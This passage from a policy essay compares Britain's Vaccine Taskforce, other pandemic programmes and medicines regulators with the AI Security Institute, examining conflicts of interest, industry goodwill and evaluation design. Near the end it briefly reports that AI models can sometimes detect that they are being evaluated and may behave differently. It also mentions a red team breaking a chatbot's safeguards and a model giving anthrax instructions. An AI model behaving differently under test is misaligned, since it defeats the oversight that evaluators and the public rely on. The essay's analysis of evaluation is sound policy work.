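The government had supported Oxford's vaccine technology since 2016, and had put more than £88 million into that work and the COVID-19 vaccine that came from it. Oxford and AstraZeneca announced their partnership on 30 April 2020, and the agreement already included access for the British population. Bingham agreed to chair the taskforce six days later. Britain's earliest deal therefore owed more to past research grants than to her leadership. The mRNA vaccines also drew on decades of research, much of it aimed at cancer.

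Companies had strong commercial reasons to move quickly. The UK government's review acknowledges that many were willing to pay for development and start manufacturing before they had a government contract. Pfizer's vaccine, for example, would very probably have existed without either taskforce.

The virus also seems to have been a fairly easy target for vaccines, since all seven of Britain's were approved. The same team with the same money would presumably have failed to develop a vaccine for HIV.

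Much of the necessary infrastructure existed too, including Oxford Biomedica's plant. The National Institute for Health and Care Research helped recruit thousands of volunteers for the Oxford trials, and the health services gave about 132 million vaccinations across the UK in 2021. By July that year, almost 87% of adults in England had received at least one dose. The taskforce did add to this infrastructure, for example by helping to pay for a register of people willing to join trials, which had more than 540,000 volunteers by August 2022.

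The taskforce most plausibly improved Britain's place in the queue and the number of doses it received in the first months. Hallett cites a study estimating that vaccines saved almost 450,000 lives in England and more than 25,000 in Scotland by March 2023, or about 17,000 a month on average. The monthly figure varied widely, but getting vaccines even a few weeks earlier could have saved thousands of lives.

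### The other pandemic programmes

Britain's other emergency programmes shared many of the taskforce's features, so they offer a rough check on how much its design contributed to its success. The Inquiry has also reported on these programmes. Hallett's *Module 5 Report* (2026), published in July, covers the buying of protective equipment, ventilators and tests, and another report, published on 19 November, covers testing and contact tracing (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2026). Auditors did not give every programme a comparable verdict, so the table lists the source of each judgement.

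| Programme | Outside leader | Emergency money | Relaxed buying rules | Clear endpoint | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine Taskforce | Yes | £5.2 billion at first | Yes | Yes: doses of approved vaccine | Value for money (National Audit Office) |
| NHS Test and Trace | Yes | More than £25 billion | Yes | No | Missed its main objective (Public Accounts Committee) |
| Protective equipment | From April 2020 | About £14.9 billion | Yes | No | Almost £10 billion wasted (Inquiry) |
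| Ventilators | No | About £700 million | Yes | Yes: 30,000 machines | A relative success (Inquiry) |
| Antivirals Taskforce | Yes | No overall budget | Unclear | Yes: two treatments in 2021 | No comparable verdict, but met its goal |

NHS Test and Trace is the hardest case for the view that the taskforce design caused the success. Its head, Dido Harding, had run a telecoms company and came from outside the civil service. The programme spent nearly five times the Vaccine Taskforce's original budget. Britain could carry out 2,000 to 3,000 tests a day in March 2020, and by February 2021 the programme was sending out 15 million rapid tests a week.

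Even so, the Public Accounts Committee concluded in October 2021 that Test and Trace had not achieved its main objective of breaking chains of infection and helping people return to normal life. According to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, the Inquiry found the system unprepared and costly, and thought people told to isolate had received too little financial and practical support. A test did little to slow the virus if the infected person could not afford to stay at home. AI evaluation has a similar weakness, because finding a dangerous ability achieves little unless the developer acts on the result.

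**Protective equipment** got an outside leader in April 2020, when Lord Deighton, a former banker who had run the London Olympics, took charge. The buying operation was already in trouble. One of its managers remembered an instruction to "buy as much PPE as we possibly could", which set no limit. Officials lacked reliable figures on stocks and use, and separate buying teams sometimes bid against each other, pushing up prices.

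The government also asked the public for offers and received about 25,000 in 15 weeks. Sorting them overwhelmed a team whose staff mostly had little experience of medical equipment. At first, one or two people did the initial checks on British suppliers and could get through about 20 a day. The Vaccine Taskforce had a much easier job, with about 190 candidate vaccines to consider and specialists who could rule most of them out.

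Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland expanded their existing procurement bodies instead of building a new emergency operation. Hallett judged that those bodies grew more easily than England's, partly because they served fewer people and dealt with suppliers more directly. The report's figures work out to about £80 a head on protective equipment in Scotland and about £240 in England. But Northern Ireland spent about £230, so a permanent body did not guarantee low spending.

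**The ventilator programme** had no comparable outside leader. Civil servants with commercial experience ran its manufacturing arm, the Ventilator Challenge, and worked with firms such as Ford, Airbus and Siemens. They signed a production contract with one consortium within 13 days. They aimed for 30,000 machines by the end of April 2020 but had only about half that number by July. Hospitals needed fewer than forecast, so missing the target did little harm. Including ventilators bought elsewhere, more than 30,000 were available by early August.

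Speed still caused mistakes. Officials bought one Chinese ventilator model designed for moving patients, and a doctor warned that using it in intensive care could kill people. The health department withdrew it within weeks and lost about £1.2 million after a partial refund. Four British suppliers also developed workable prototypes that nobody ordered.

The Antivirals Taskforce, announced in April 2021, was meant only to obtain COVID-19 drugs that people could take at home. Its chair, Eddie Gray, came from the drug industry. In a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Gray suggested that his appointment took so long because officials did not really want an outsider. According to a campaign group's closing statement to the Inquiry (2025), the taskforce had no overall budget and needed Treasury approval for its purchases, and Treasury officials questioned the medical case for them. It still bought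 two drugs, and the MHRA had approved both by the end of 2021. The campaigners, who represented people at high risk from the virus, argued that this success hid how badly the government had served those patients.

Research on existing drugs also produced a major success without a taskforce led by an outsider. The RECOVERY trial, run by Oxford researchers in NHS hospitals, showed that a cheap steroid, dexamethasone, reduced deaths among seriously ill patients. Hallett cites estimates that the drug had saved 22,000 lives in Britain and a million worldwide by March 2021. The health department had a Therapeutics Taskforce from April 2020, but a department official led it, and the trial depended mainly on existing hospitals and researchers.

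### What five programmes can show

Test and Trace shows that outside leadership, emergency money and relaxed rules do not guarantee success. The ventilator programme suggests that a government can sometimes manage without an outside leader, and the Antivirals Taskforce suggests that it can manage without giving a taskforce a large budget of its own. These features may still have helped the Vaccine Taskforce, since how much an outside expert helps may depend on the problem.

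A clear endpoint is the only feature in the table that separates the three better results from the two worse ones. That fits Coleman and Lawrence's view that measurable aims explain much of the vaccine unit's success, but the evidence is thin. Even if endpoints made no difference, a feature shared by three of the five programmes would have a one in ten chance of exactly matching the three better results. With four features to compare, a chance match on one of them would not be very surprising. Anyone drawing up such a table also knows which programmes went well, and may describe those programmes' goals as clearer than they were.

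The programmes with clear endpoints also had simpler jobs. The government could count vaccines, ventilators and courses of drugs, and a few companies could supply them. Test and Trace had to change what millions of people did. A clearer target might have produced more tests without persuading more people to isolate. A limit on purchases of protective equipment would probably have helped more, since so much of it went to waste.

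Comparisons within a single programme are more informative, because more of the circumstances are the same. Two teams bought protective equipment, UK Make from British factories and China Buy from China, and both relied on the health department's money and approval process. UK Make chose its manufacturers instead of waiting for offers, and gave each product to a specialist team that guided suppliers through all eight stages of approval. Hallett found performance problems in 29% of UK Make's contracts, compared with 56% of China Buy's.

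Better organisation may explain part of that gap, but location probably explains some of it too. Chinese travel restrictions made it hard for officials to check goods before they left the factory, while British factories were much easier to supervise. Deighton extended the specialist teams to the rest of the buying operation in July 2020, after the worst shortages were over, so the new structure never operated under the same pressure as the old one.

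## Conflicts of interest when experts come from the industry

The people best able to judge a vaccine company in 2020 had usually worked in the industry, and some still owned shares in it. Those shares caused most of the vaccine programmes' trouble over conflicts of interest. Experts may also go easy on a company because they hope to work there later. Even if no staff member has a personal stake, an organisation has a conflict of interest when it needs a company's goodwill to do its work. An AI evaluation body faces all three problems, and its dependence on goodwill is the hardest to fix because, unlike shares, it cannot be sold.

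### Shares in the vaccine companies

Kate Bingham was a professional biotech investor. *First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham* (Bingham, 2025) describes a thorough check of her interests, which the Cabinet Office signed off before her appointment. She left the board of Alchemab, a biotech company, and an Oxford University board that advised on spin-out companies. Her firm, SV Health Investors, agreed that its funds would not invest in COVID-19 vaccine companies while she chaired the taskforce. An investment trust managed by the firm also stopped trading vaccine shares in 2020 and for 12 months after she left. As a result, the trust could not keep its holdings in line with the market, and any cost fell on investors who had no part in her appointment.

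These rules covered vaccines, but the firm had other dealings with the state. Two months after Bingham's appointment, it announced a £49 million investment in one of its funds by the government-owned British Patient Capital. *Vaccine taskforce chief may benefit from £49m UK investment* (Stewart, 2020) reported that the firm had earned at least £1.9 million in fees from that fund in 2019, and that Bingham appeared to receive a share of the firm's profits. The firm's announcement mentioned her new government job. The business department replied that she had declared the investment and that "appropriate mitigations" were in place, but did not name them.

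The fund also held a stake in Alchemab. According to Goodwin, a reporter for The London Economic, the department said that Bingham no longer knew about or influenced the company's operations. That answer does not address whether she could profit from the stake. Still, Bingham did not invest in preventive vaccines, and nothing in these reports suggests that she steered a vaccine contract towards her own interests.

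Critics also accused Bingham of giving investors useful information. At a conference that cost $200 to attend, she showed financiers a list of vaccines the government was watching, some of them made by publicly traded companies. She said that she had relied on public information and that the experts there could have worked out most of it themselves. Even if that is true, an official's view of which products look promising can be valuable to investors, and officials who have sold their own shares can still disclose it.

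Sir Patrick Vallance had a more direct interest. The Jersey Evening Post (2020) reported that he held 43,111 shares in GSK, worth about £600,000, as a deferred bonus from his time as a senior executive there. In July 2020 Britain had reserved 60 million doses of the vaccine that GSK was developing with Sanofi. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, learned about the shares from a newspaper but denied that they created a conflict.

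*Conflicts of interest among the UK government's covid-19 advisers* (Thacker, 2020) quotes the government's defence that Vallance had no input into commercial decisions on vaccines. Ministers made those decisions, but Vallance led the expert panel that advised on vaccines, so the separation was incomplete. The financial temptation was probably small. A 1% rise in GSK's share price would have been worth about £6,000 to him, and one uncertain vaccine contract was unlikely to move the price of such a large company much.

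Secrecy did more damage than the shares. Outside experts had to declare their interests and withdraw from decisions where a conflict arose, as the business minister Amanda Solloway told Parliament (Solloway (2020), in *Coronavirus*). But the public could not see the declarations. Thacker asked for the declarations of Sir John Bell, an adviser with £773,000 of shares in Roche. The company had sold the government £13.5 million of antibody tests. Bell said he had declared the shares and had no part in the purchase. The department did not provide the forms and told Thacker that Bell was not a member of the taskforce, although its press release had listed him as one. The government later published a register of interests for its main scientific advisory group on COVID-19, according to Research Professional News.

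### How Moncef Slaoui kept his shares

Moncef Slaoui, the chief scientist of Operation Warp Speed, had once run GSK's vaccine business and sat on Moderna's board. American officials normally have to disclose their finances and sell any investments that conflict with their work. Slaoui would not take the job on those terms, ProPublica reported, so the administration hired him as a contractor. He left Moderna's board and sold $12 million of Moderna shares, but kept about $10 million of GSK shares, which he called his retirement. The programme then awarded GSK and Sanofi a contract worth up to $2.1 billion.

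NPR's *After Months Of Questions, A Key Operation Warp Speed Adviser's Contract Emerges* explains what he promised in return. He would donate to cancer research any gain in his Moderna shares between the evening before his appointment and their sale. If his GSK shares rose by more than an index of drug companies, he would donate the difference to the National Institutes of Health. For example, if GSK rose by 20% and the index by 15%, he would donate $500,000 and keep the other $1.5 million of his gain.

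Using an index was reasonable because it separated GSK's performance from the industry's, although Warp Speed's spending may have benefited other drug companies too. The timing was much harder to defend, because the contract allowed the donation to wait until both Slaoui and his wife, who was 50, had died.

The health department replied that Slaoui only gave advice, and that a board including two cabinet secretaries approved the spending. Slaoui also denied being a decision-maker but acknowledged having "significant influence". A government contracts lawyer told NPR that the arrangement was not very unusual for such an expert, and was probably quicker than the full ethics process. The campaign group Public Citizen disagreed, arguing in its *Complaint to HHS and OPM Re* that Slaoui, the programme's co-leader, was effectively a government official.

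Britain's chief scientific adviser held GSK shares, but there is little sign that they changed which vaccines the government bought. Although Britain backed the GSK-Sanofi vaccine, the European Union and Canada also ordered it, so it was a conventional choice.

The certificates for two less prominent advisers were arguably more worrying, because colleagues can only allow for a conflict they know about. The health department had certified that the companies these advisers invested in were not working on COVID-19 products, but both advisers owned shares in Pfizer.

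### Why an examiner's conflict does more harm

A buyer with a conflict of interest may pay too much or choose the wrong product. In 2020 the approval panels, the regulators and the range of vaccines limited the damage this could do, though a bad choice could still have caused delays, and therefore deaths.

An examiner's work is much less useful if people do not believe it. Ian Hogarth's main argument for a government testing team, in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), was that the state should not have to rely on companies "marking their own homework". A government team with a stake in those companies would not solve that problem. Outsiders also cannot check all of AISI's findings because, according to The New York Times, the institute keeps much of its research private.

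Suppose one in five new models has a serious hazard, and an honest tester finds it 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the tester finds nothing, the chance that the model is hazardous falls from 20% to about 5%. But readers have no way of knowing whether the tester is honest. If they think there is a one in four chance that the tester would hide a bad result, a clean report lowers their estimate of the risk only to 9%, even if the tester is completely honest. If they think the chance is one in two, their estimate falls only to 13%.

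When a tester who is friendly to a company reports a hazard in its models, the report is still believable, because the tester would have no reason to invent one. The exception is a tester who owns shares in a rival. Someone with shares in Anthropic might gain from a harsh report on OpenAI, so withdrawing only from tests of Anthropic's models would not be enough.

### Ian Hogarth's investments

Hogarth had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups, according to Tech Monitor. The stakes he promised to sell included those in companies building foundation models and companies making safety tools for them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) lists four companies that fell directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold his shares in the first three and arranged not to profit personally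 from Stability AI. He also sold his stake in Faculty, although officials had not considered it a conflict. Selling it was sensible because Faculty soon became one of the taskforce's partners.

Hogarth's terms were stricter than Slaoui's. He sold his holdings at their June 2023 value, regardless of when the sales went through, so he could not profit from any rise in value after he took the job. He called selling an "expensive" choice. In the spring of 2026 The New York Times reported that Anthropic could soon be worth $900 billion, up from about $4 billion at the start of 2023. At that valuation, a £10,000 stake from early 2023 would have grown to about £2.25 million, ignoring dilution from later share issues.

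Hogarth is still a partner at Plural, an investment firm, but takes no part in its decisions about companies within AISI's scope. At the institute, he must stay out of purchases from companies he has a financial interest in, and he may not share confidential information with his outside interests. These rules are reasonable, but they rely on Hogarth noticing when a conversation in one job becomes useful in the other.

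The published register covers only the chair. In 2023 the government intended to apply similar rules to other members of the taskforce, but AISI does not appear to have published a policy on its researchers' investments. The civil service's general rules on conflicts apply to AISI employees, but a reader of an AISI report cannot easily tell whether any of the testers still own shares in the company whose model they tested. This matters more for AI than for vaccines, because leading AI companies often pay their staff partly in shares that are difficult to sell.

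### Jobs before and after government

Several of AISI's leaders came from the companies it tests. For example, Jade Leung once led OpenAI's governance team, and Geoffrey Irving worked at Google DeepMind. Besides their expertise, they may have brought friendships at those companies and some of the same assumptions, which selling shares cannot remove.

There is much less public evidence of AISI's testers leaving for AI companies. Leung has taken a part-time post at Stanford University, and Irving's announcement did not name a new employer. But the prospect of a job at an AI company can affect testers' work even if they never leave. In 2018 the economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. The extra patents also seemed to be of lower quality, which suggests that the examiners were lenient rather than that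 the inventions were better.

The prospect of a better job can also make people work harder. Elisabeth Kempf found that credit-rating analysts who left for investment banks had generally been more accurate than their colleagues. An AI company might well prefer to hire the tester who found its worst faults. But a tester could reasonably fear that finding such faults would hurt their chances of being hired, especially if the faults would embarrass the company.

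Rishi Sunak, who created the institute as prime minister, became a paid senior adviser to Anthropic in 2025. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments concluded in its *Business Appointment Application* (2025) that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward. Sunak had met the company only in groups, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specific to it. The committee was more worried that he might give the company unfair access to government or inside information.

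The committee therefore advised him not to lobby the British government for Anthropic, contact it on the company's behalf or advise on bids for government work. He should also limit his advice to broad strategy, economics and geopolitics. He told the committee that he would donate his pay to charity. The restrictions were to last for two years from the day he left office, but 14 months had already passed, so only about ten remained. A ban on using privileged information has no time limit, but it is the hardest condition to check.

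The second case involved Matt Clifford, who chaired the research funder ARIA and had been an AI adviser to the prime minister. According to a letter to Parliament from the science minister, McDonald (2026), officials learned on 31 July that Clifford intended to join Anthropic. They decided he could remain chair if he withdrew from decisions that might benefit the company and protected ARIA's confidential information. His new job became public on 2 September.

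Two days later the chair of Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this a clear conflict of interest. In the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether the government ever considered a conflict too serious for recusal to resolve. Clifford decided to resign on 6 September. The Guardian described the resignation as forced, while Clifford presented it as a choice (Stan, *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, 2026).

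Clifford's arrangement may have been workable, since other people could have handled any grants involving Anthropic. But the officials had judged whether they could manage the conflict, which did not settle whether MPs could trust the result. If an evaluation body clears a conflict in private, people may not accept that decision once it becomes public.

### Depending on the companies' goodwill

AISI would have a conflict of interest even if none of its staff owned shares in AI companies or wanted to work for one, because it works closely with the developers whose models it tests. It has signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind that extends their existing partnership. Joint research helps AISI's scientists understand the models and may lead to safer ones, but it also gives both sides a reason to avoid damaging the relationship.

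The British government's 2025 agreement with Anthropic is broad, though not legally binding. According to the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, it covers research and evaluation with AISI, the use of Anthropic's models in public services, data on how AI affects jobs, and support for British start-ups. A damaging test result could therefore cause trouble for officials who have nothing to do with testing. OpenAI's £5.6 million contribution to the Alignment Project creates a similar but smaller problem, because AISI could replace the money much more easily than access to OpenAI's models.

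The pressure can affect even honest staff. Suppose an institute expects to test four of a company's models next year, and believes that publishing a harsh report carries a 30% chance of losing access to all of them. Publishing would then mean losing 1.2 evaluations on average. Unless the report would do more good than those evaluations, staff who care only about public safety might decide to keep quiet, even if the company has made no threat. Losing access is a real risk. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute in September 2026.

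AISI's record suggests that goodwill has not stopped it from reporting problems. The institute says it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and its red team told The New York Times that it had broken the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. But in the same article, the newspaper agreed not to name a system that had given the testers instructions for making anthrax. There were good safety reasons to withhold the name, though doing so also spared the developer some embarrassment. Outsiders cannot tell how often AISI softens or delays a finding for weaker reasons.

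### What strict rules would cost

Slaoui's refusal to sell his GSK shares shows that strict rules can deter an expert the government wants, though Hogarth's decision to sell shows that some experts will accept them. AISI already pays far less than the companies do, so a rule that also makes experts give up valuable shares will put some off. Loose rules make recruitment easier but give readers reason to doubt any reassuring report.

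Recusal is also a bigger loss in AI than it was in vaccine buying. The Vaccine Taskforce could exclude someone from one of its seven deals and still use them on the other six. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so several members of a testing team could come from the same one. If three members of a ten-person team came from OpenAI, excluding them from tests of OpenAI's models would remove the people who know the company's methods best.

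The rules could vary with the job. The people who choose what to test and who sign the final report should own no shares in any AI developer. Former employees could still help build the tests, provided someone else judges the results. Engineers who maintain the software need even fewer restrictions, but anyone with access to unpublished results should have to declare their investments.

A waiting period before leavers could join a developer would reduce the temptation to please a future employer. Two years would be too long for most researchers, because a government "tour of duty" is attractive partly because they can return to industry. Six months would be more realistic, and long enough for much of what they know about unreleased models to go out of date. If AISI paid leavers during the wait, each would cost up to £72,500, based on its top pay below senior leadership. If a technical team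 of 100 lost between 20 and 50 people a year, the total would be at most £1.5 million to £3.6 million, or up to 4% of the institute's planned funding. The real cost would be lower, since many leavers would not join a developer.

### Remedies from other fields

Research on drug approval supports the case for selling shares. In a 2014 study of 15 years of votes by outside advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration, Genevieve Pham-Kanter found that advisers with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review tended to vote in its favour. Those who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias. A team drawn from several AI companies may therefore be safer than one mostly from a single company, though drug advisers' consulting fees are not quite the same as an AI researcher's shares.

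The evidence from pollution testing is stronger because it comes from an experiment. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly selected some factories for a different system. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

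AISI already has the central fund, since taxpayers pay its staff, but it depends on the companies for access to their models. The closest equivalent to random assignment would be a right to test models whether or not the company agrees. AISI could copy the repeat measurements without any new law by asking outsiders to redo a random sample of its tests.

Publishing results helps most if an institute commits to it before seeing them. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by the American government. Before 2000, when researchers did not have to register their main outcome in advance, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit, compared with two of 25 afterwards. Other things changed over those years, but the fall is large enough to suggest that researchers had been choosing the most flattering result. AISI could register its main tests with an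 outside body before it receives a model, and fix a date for publishing the results. It could keep dangerous details secret and still report whether the model's safeguards had failed.

A second tester makes it harder to hide a problem. In the earlier example, readers think there is a one in four chance that a tester would hide a bad result. If two such testers work independently and neither reports a hazard, the chance that the model has one falls to about 4%, slightly better than after a clean report from a single tester whom everyone trusts. But if the same pressure from the developer would make both hide the result, the chance falls only to 6.5%. At least one tester should therefore not depend on the developer's goodwill, such as a university team that pays for access as an ordinary customer after the model goes on sale.

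## Who judged whether the vaccines worked

The Vaccine Taskforce and Operation Warp Speed bought vaccines, but neither could license them. Medicines regulators that had existed long before the pandemic judged whether the vaccines worked, which spared both programmes a serious conflict of interest. Britain had paid part of the price in advance, so a taskforce that also judged the trial results would have had a strong reason to approve what it had bought.

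### Buying, licensing and using a vaccine

Britain split the work between three bodies. The taskforce chose which vaccines to order. The MHRA judged whether each one worked and was acceptably safe, meaning its expected benefits to the population outweighed its risks. The Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI), a panel of independent experts, then advised on who should receive which vaccine. In its opening statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the MHRA said it had no part in buying vaccines or recommending their use, and that the JCVI had no influence on authorisation.

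The AstraZeneca vaccine shows why it helped to separate the last two jobs. In February 2021 the MHRA began receiving reports of a rare and dangerous clotting disorder in people who had received it. The agency updated its guidance to doctors but did not withdraw the vaccine, because the benefits still outweighed the risks for the population as a whole. The JCVI changed its advice, and younger adults received other vaccines instead. Both decisions were reasonable, because the MHRA had to decide whether the vaccine was good enough to supply at all, while the JCVI could also consider which alternatives were in stock and how much danger the virus posed to each age group.

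The law did not clearly separate the buyer of the vaccines from their judge. The MHRA makes its own operational decisions, but legally it is part of the health department and acts for the health secretary, who also sat on the panel of ministers that approved vaccine purchases. In September 2020 the agency and the health secretary agreed that a minister would formally take the licensing decisions on COVID-19 products. The minister would act on advice from the MHRA and from the Commission on Human Medicines, an independent expert committee, so the MHRA's approval of a vaccine was formally advice that a minister accepted.

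The taskforce at least belonged to a different department from the MHRA when the first vaccines were approved. It became a joint unit of the business and health departments only in August 2021, according to the UK government's review. The MHRA told the Inquiry that it protected its independence throughout, but any regulator would say so. Regulators in other countries approved the Pfizer vaccine within weeks, on much the same terms, which is more persuasive evidence.

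In the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made the decision. It too belonged to a department that was buying vaccines, HHS.

### How the MHRA saved time

A regulator normally receives the evidence for a new medicine in one package after the trials end. In a rolling review, the company sends each set of data as soon as it is ready. If the laboratory and manufacturing data take eight weeks to check and the final trial results take two, a regulator that waits for everything needs ten weeks after the trial ends. One that has already checked the laboratory and manufacturing data by then needs only two.

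The MHRA began its rolling review of the Pfizer vaccine in October 2020, according to the MHRA's *UK medicines regulator gives approval for first UK COVID-19 vaccine*. Pfizer announced its final efficacy results on 18 November, and the MHRA approved the vaccine two weeks later. Rolling review is like spending at risk, except that regulators risk staff time instead of money. European regulators, for example, reviewed CureVac's data for months before the company withdrew its vaccine.

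The MHRA also used a faster legal route, Regulation 174 of the Human Medicines Regulations 2012, which allows the temporary supply of an unlicensed medicine in an emergency such as a pandemic. The permission covered only identified batches of vaccine and was not a full marketing authorisation, according to the MHRA's *Freedom of Information request on COVID19 Vaccine Information (FOI 20-581)* (2021). The MHRA's own laboratory tested every batch. EU law already let member states authorise medicines temporarily in this way, although some ministers credited Brexit for the early approval.

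The speed attracted criticism. The EU's medicines agency pointed out that it was working towards a longer-term authorisation that required more checks (Research Professional News, *Regulator says ‘no corners have been cut’ on safety assessment*). Anthony Fauci, the American government's best-known infectious disease expert, suggested that Britain had rushed, then retracted the remark, saying he "did not mean to imply any sloppiness" (Medical Xpress, 2020).

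The later evidence favours the MHRA. Experts commissioned by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) found that rolling review had not made the vaccines or the trials any less safe or effective. Hallett also concluded that the vaccines had gone through rigorous trials and regulatory approval. The FDA authorised the Pfizer vaccine only nine days after the MHRA, and the EU followed ten days after that. The FDA used some of the extra time for a public meeting of its outside advisers, which probably helped Americans trust the decision.

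### What the FDA asked for

The FDA set its efficacy threshold in guidance on 30 June 2020 (Mezher, 2020, *Marks on COVID-19 vaccine efficacy, EUAs and challenge trials*). The first large American trials began four weeks later, so nobody could adjust the threshold to suit a disappointing vaccine.

Efficacy measures how much a vaccine reduces the risk of disease:

efficacy = 1 − (share of the vaccinated group who fall ill ÷ share of the placebo group who fall ill)

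In a briefing document that October, the FDA (2020) listed what a company needed for emergency authorisation. The main requirements for its large final-stage trial were:

- estimated efficacy of at least 50%
- a lower confidence bound above 30%
- a median of at least two months' follow-up after the last dose

The second requirement prevented a company from passing through luck in a small trial. If 20 people fall ill in the placebo group and 10 in a vaccinated group of equal size, the estimated efficacy is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from below zero to 77%, so the vaccine might be useless. If the numbers are 120 and 60, the estimate is still 50%, but the interval narrows to between 32% and 63%, and the vaccine passes. Pfizer's vaccine passed easily, with 162 cases in the placebo group and eight in the vaccinated group, an efficacy of 95%.

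The law on emergency authorisation required the FDA to find only that a product "may be effective" and that its known and potential benefits outweighed its risks. But the agency chose to ask for clear and compelling evidence from at least one large trial, because millions of healthy people would receive the vaccine. It also wanted safety data on well over 3,000 vaccinated people and proof that each factory could make consistent batches.

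The agencies did accept less follow-up than usual. For a full licence, the FDA wanted companies to track serious side effects for at least six months. But even a longer trial would probably have missed the rarest side effects. If a side effect strikes one person in 100,000, a trial that vaccinates 20,000 people has only an 18% chance of including at least one case.

Regulators therefore kept monitoring the vaccines after approval. The MHRA planned this well before the first vaccination and combined several methods, including the Yellow Card scheme, through which doctors and patients report suspected side effects. It received roughly 500,000 reports during the pandemic. It investigated the AstraZeneca clots and, in June 2021, added warnings about heart inflammation to the information for the mRNA vaccines. Hallett found that the authorities had identified safety concerns quickly, but recommended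 giving regulators up-to-date patient data from across Britain so they could work faster.

### The argument over two months

The follow-up rule became a political problem because of the American presidential election on 3 November 2020. To meet the rule by then, a company would have needed to give half its volunteers their last dose by early September. President Trump had repeatedly said that a vaccine could be ready before the vote.

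On 23 September the president's chief of staff, Mark Meadows, telephoned the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, to complain about the new guidance. Kaplan, LaFraniere and colleagues (2020) reported that Meadows called it unnecessary and said the White House would not approve it. The FDA then put the two-month rule in a briefing document for an advisory committee and posted the document on 6 October, according to WHYY's *FDA discloses vaccine guidelines blocked by White House*. It released the formal guidance later that day. Roll Call's *FDA releases high coronavirus vaccine standards despite White House resistance* (2020) reported that Trump called the rules "just another political hit job".

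The White House could delay the guidance but could not easily stop it from influencing the companies, because Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine division, had already told them what he expected. The guidance was not binding, but the companies had strong reason to follow it because they could not supply a vaccine without the agency's authorisation. This protection had limits, since Trump could have dismissed Hahn. An agency without legal powers would have been much less able to resist the White House.

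### Did Britain copy the wrong half of the vaccine effort?

Permanent organisations, rather than taskforces, did the part of the vaccine effort that most resembles AI evaluation. They examined other people's products and judged whether they were safe enough. The table shows who did each job in Britain.

| Job | COVID-19 vaccines | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Set the standard | MHRA, following international norms | Mostly each developer, in its own safety policy |
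| Produce the evidence | Companies and universities, through clinical trials | Developers and AISI |
| Decide on release | A minister, on the MHRA's advice | The developer |
| Advise on use | JCVI | Cyber security officials and sector regulators, within their fields |
| Watch for harm afterwards | MHRA | No single body |

The MHRA had resources that a new unit could not acquire in a few months. *Witness Statement of Dame June Munro Raine CBE* (Raine, 2025) puts its workforce in 2020–21 at the equivalent of 1,388 full-time staff, although most of them presumably had other medicines and devices to regulate. Its laboratories produce more than 90% of the international reference standards for biological medicines. June Raine, the chief executive, had worked in medicines regulation since 1985. The agency also set up its own COVID-19 taskforce under a senior official, which shows that a permanent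 body can use a temporary team for urgent work.

On this evidence, ministers in 2023 should have modelled their AI testers on the vaccine regulator rather than on the body that bought the vaccines. But the MHRA and the FDA could move quickly because they already knew what a good trial looked like, and AI evaluation lacks most of what they relied on.

A vaccine trial measures the outcome that matters, whether people fall ill. AI testers cannot give a model to some criminals, withhold it from others and compare the number of attacks. They measure substitutes, such as whether a model can answer a virologist's questions or break into a mock network. Medicines regulators call such a substitute a surrogate endpoint and treat it cautiously. The FDA was prepared to consider the immune response as a surrogate for protection against COVID-19, but only once there was evidence that it was reasonably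 likely to predict that protection. Nobody has comparable evidence linking a model's test scores to the number of attacks it would cause.

Uplift studies come closest to a clinical trial, because researchers can randomly assign people to work with or without a model. If 10% of novices complete a task using internet search and 20% complete it with the model's help, a study needs about 400 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Recruiting that many for each new model would be slow, and the task would still be a safe substitute for the dangerous one.

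An AI model may also behave differently because it is being tested. In late-stage vaccine trials, neither the volunteers nor the researchers treating them usually know who has received the vaccine, so their expectations cannot distort the results. An AI model, however, can sometimes tell that it is being evaluated. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) cites research in which models did so with up to 80% accuracy. The New York Times reports that AISI is studying whether models then change their behaviour.

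AI evaluation also lacks agreed thresholds. Rost notes that AI companies' safety policies have no common definition of a dangerous capability, and that tests can reveal such a capability but cannot prove that a model lacks it. The burden of proof is also reversed. A company cannot sell a vaccine if the trial is too small to give a clear answer, but it can release an AI model if the evaluation is too short to find a hazard.

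A new evaluation body has to invent its methods while it uses them, and a start-up culture may suit that work better than a regulator's procedures. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, attributes its success to early political support, "freedom to operate", money and talented staff, according to *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* from CEPA, a Washington think tank. The institute's record gives his claim some support, though he is likely to think well of a culture he helped create. If Parliament had written the tests of 2023 into law, they would have been too easy within a year or two.

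Ministers never intended the institute to replace regulation completely. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* described understanding the risks as a first step, which would then inform the rules. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, still calls itself a research organisation that informs governments.

The lack of settled methods for evaluating AI is a weaker argument against legal powers than it may seem. American law requires a vaccine to be "safe, pure and potent". The FDA chose the 50% efficacy threshold itself and could revise it as the science changed. A law on AI could similarly state what developers must show and leave the tests to specialists.

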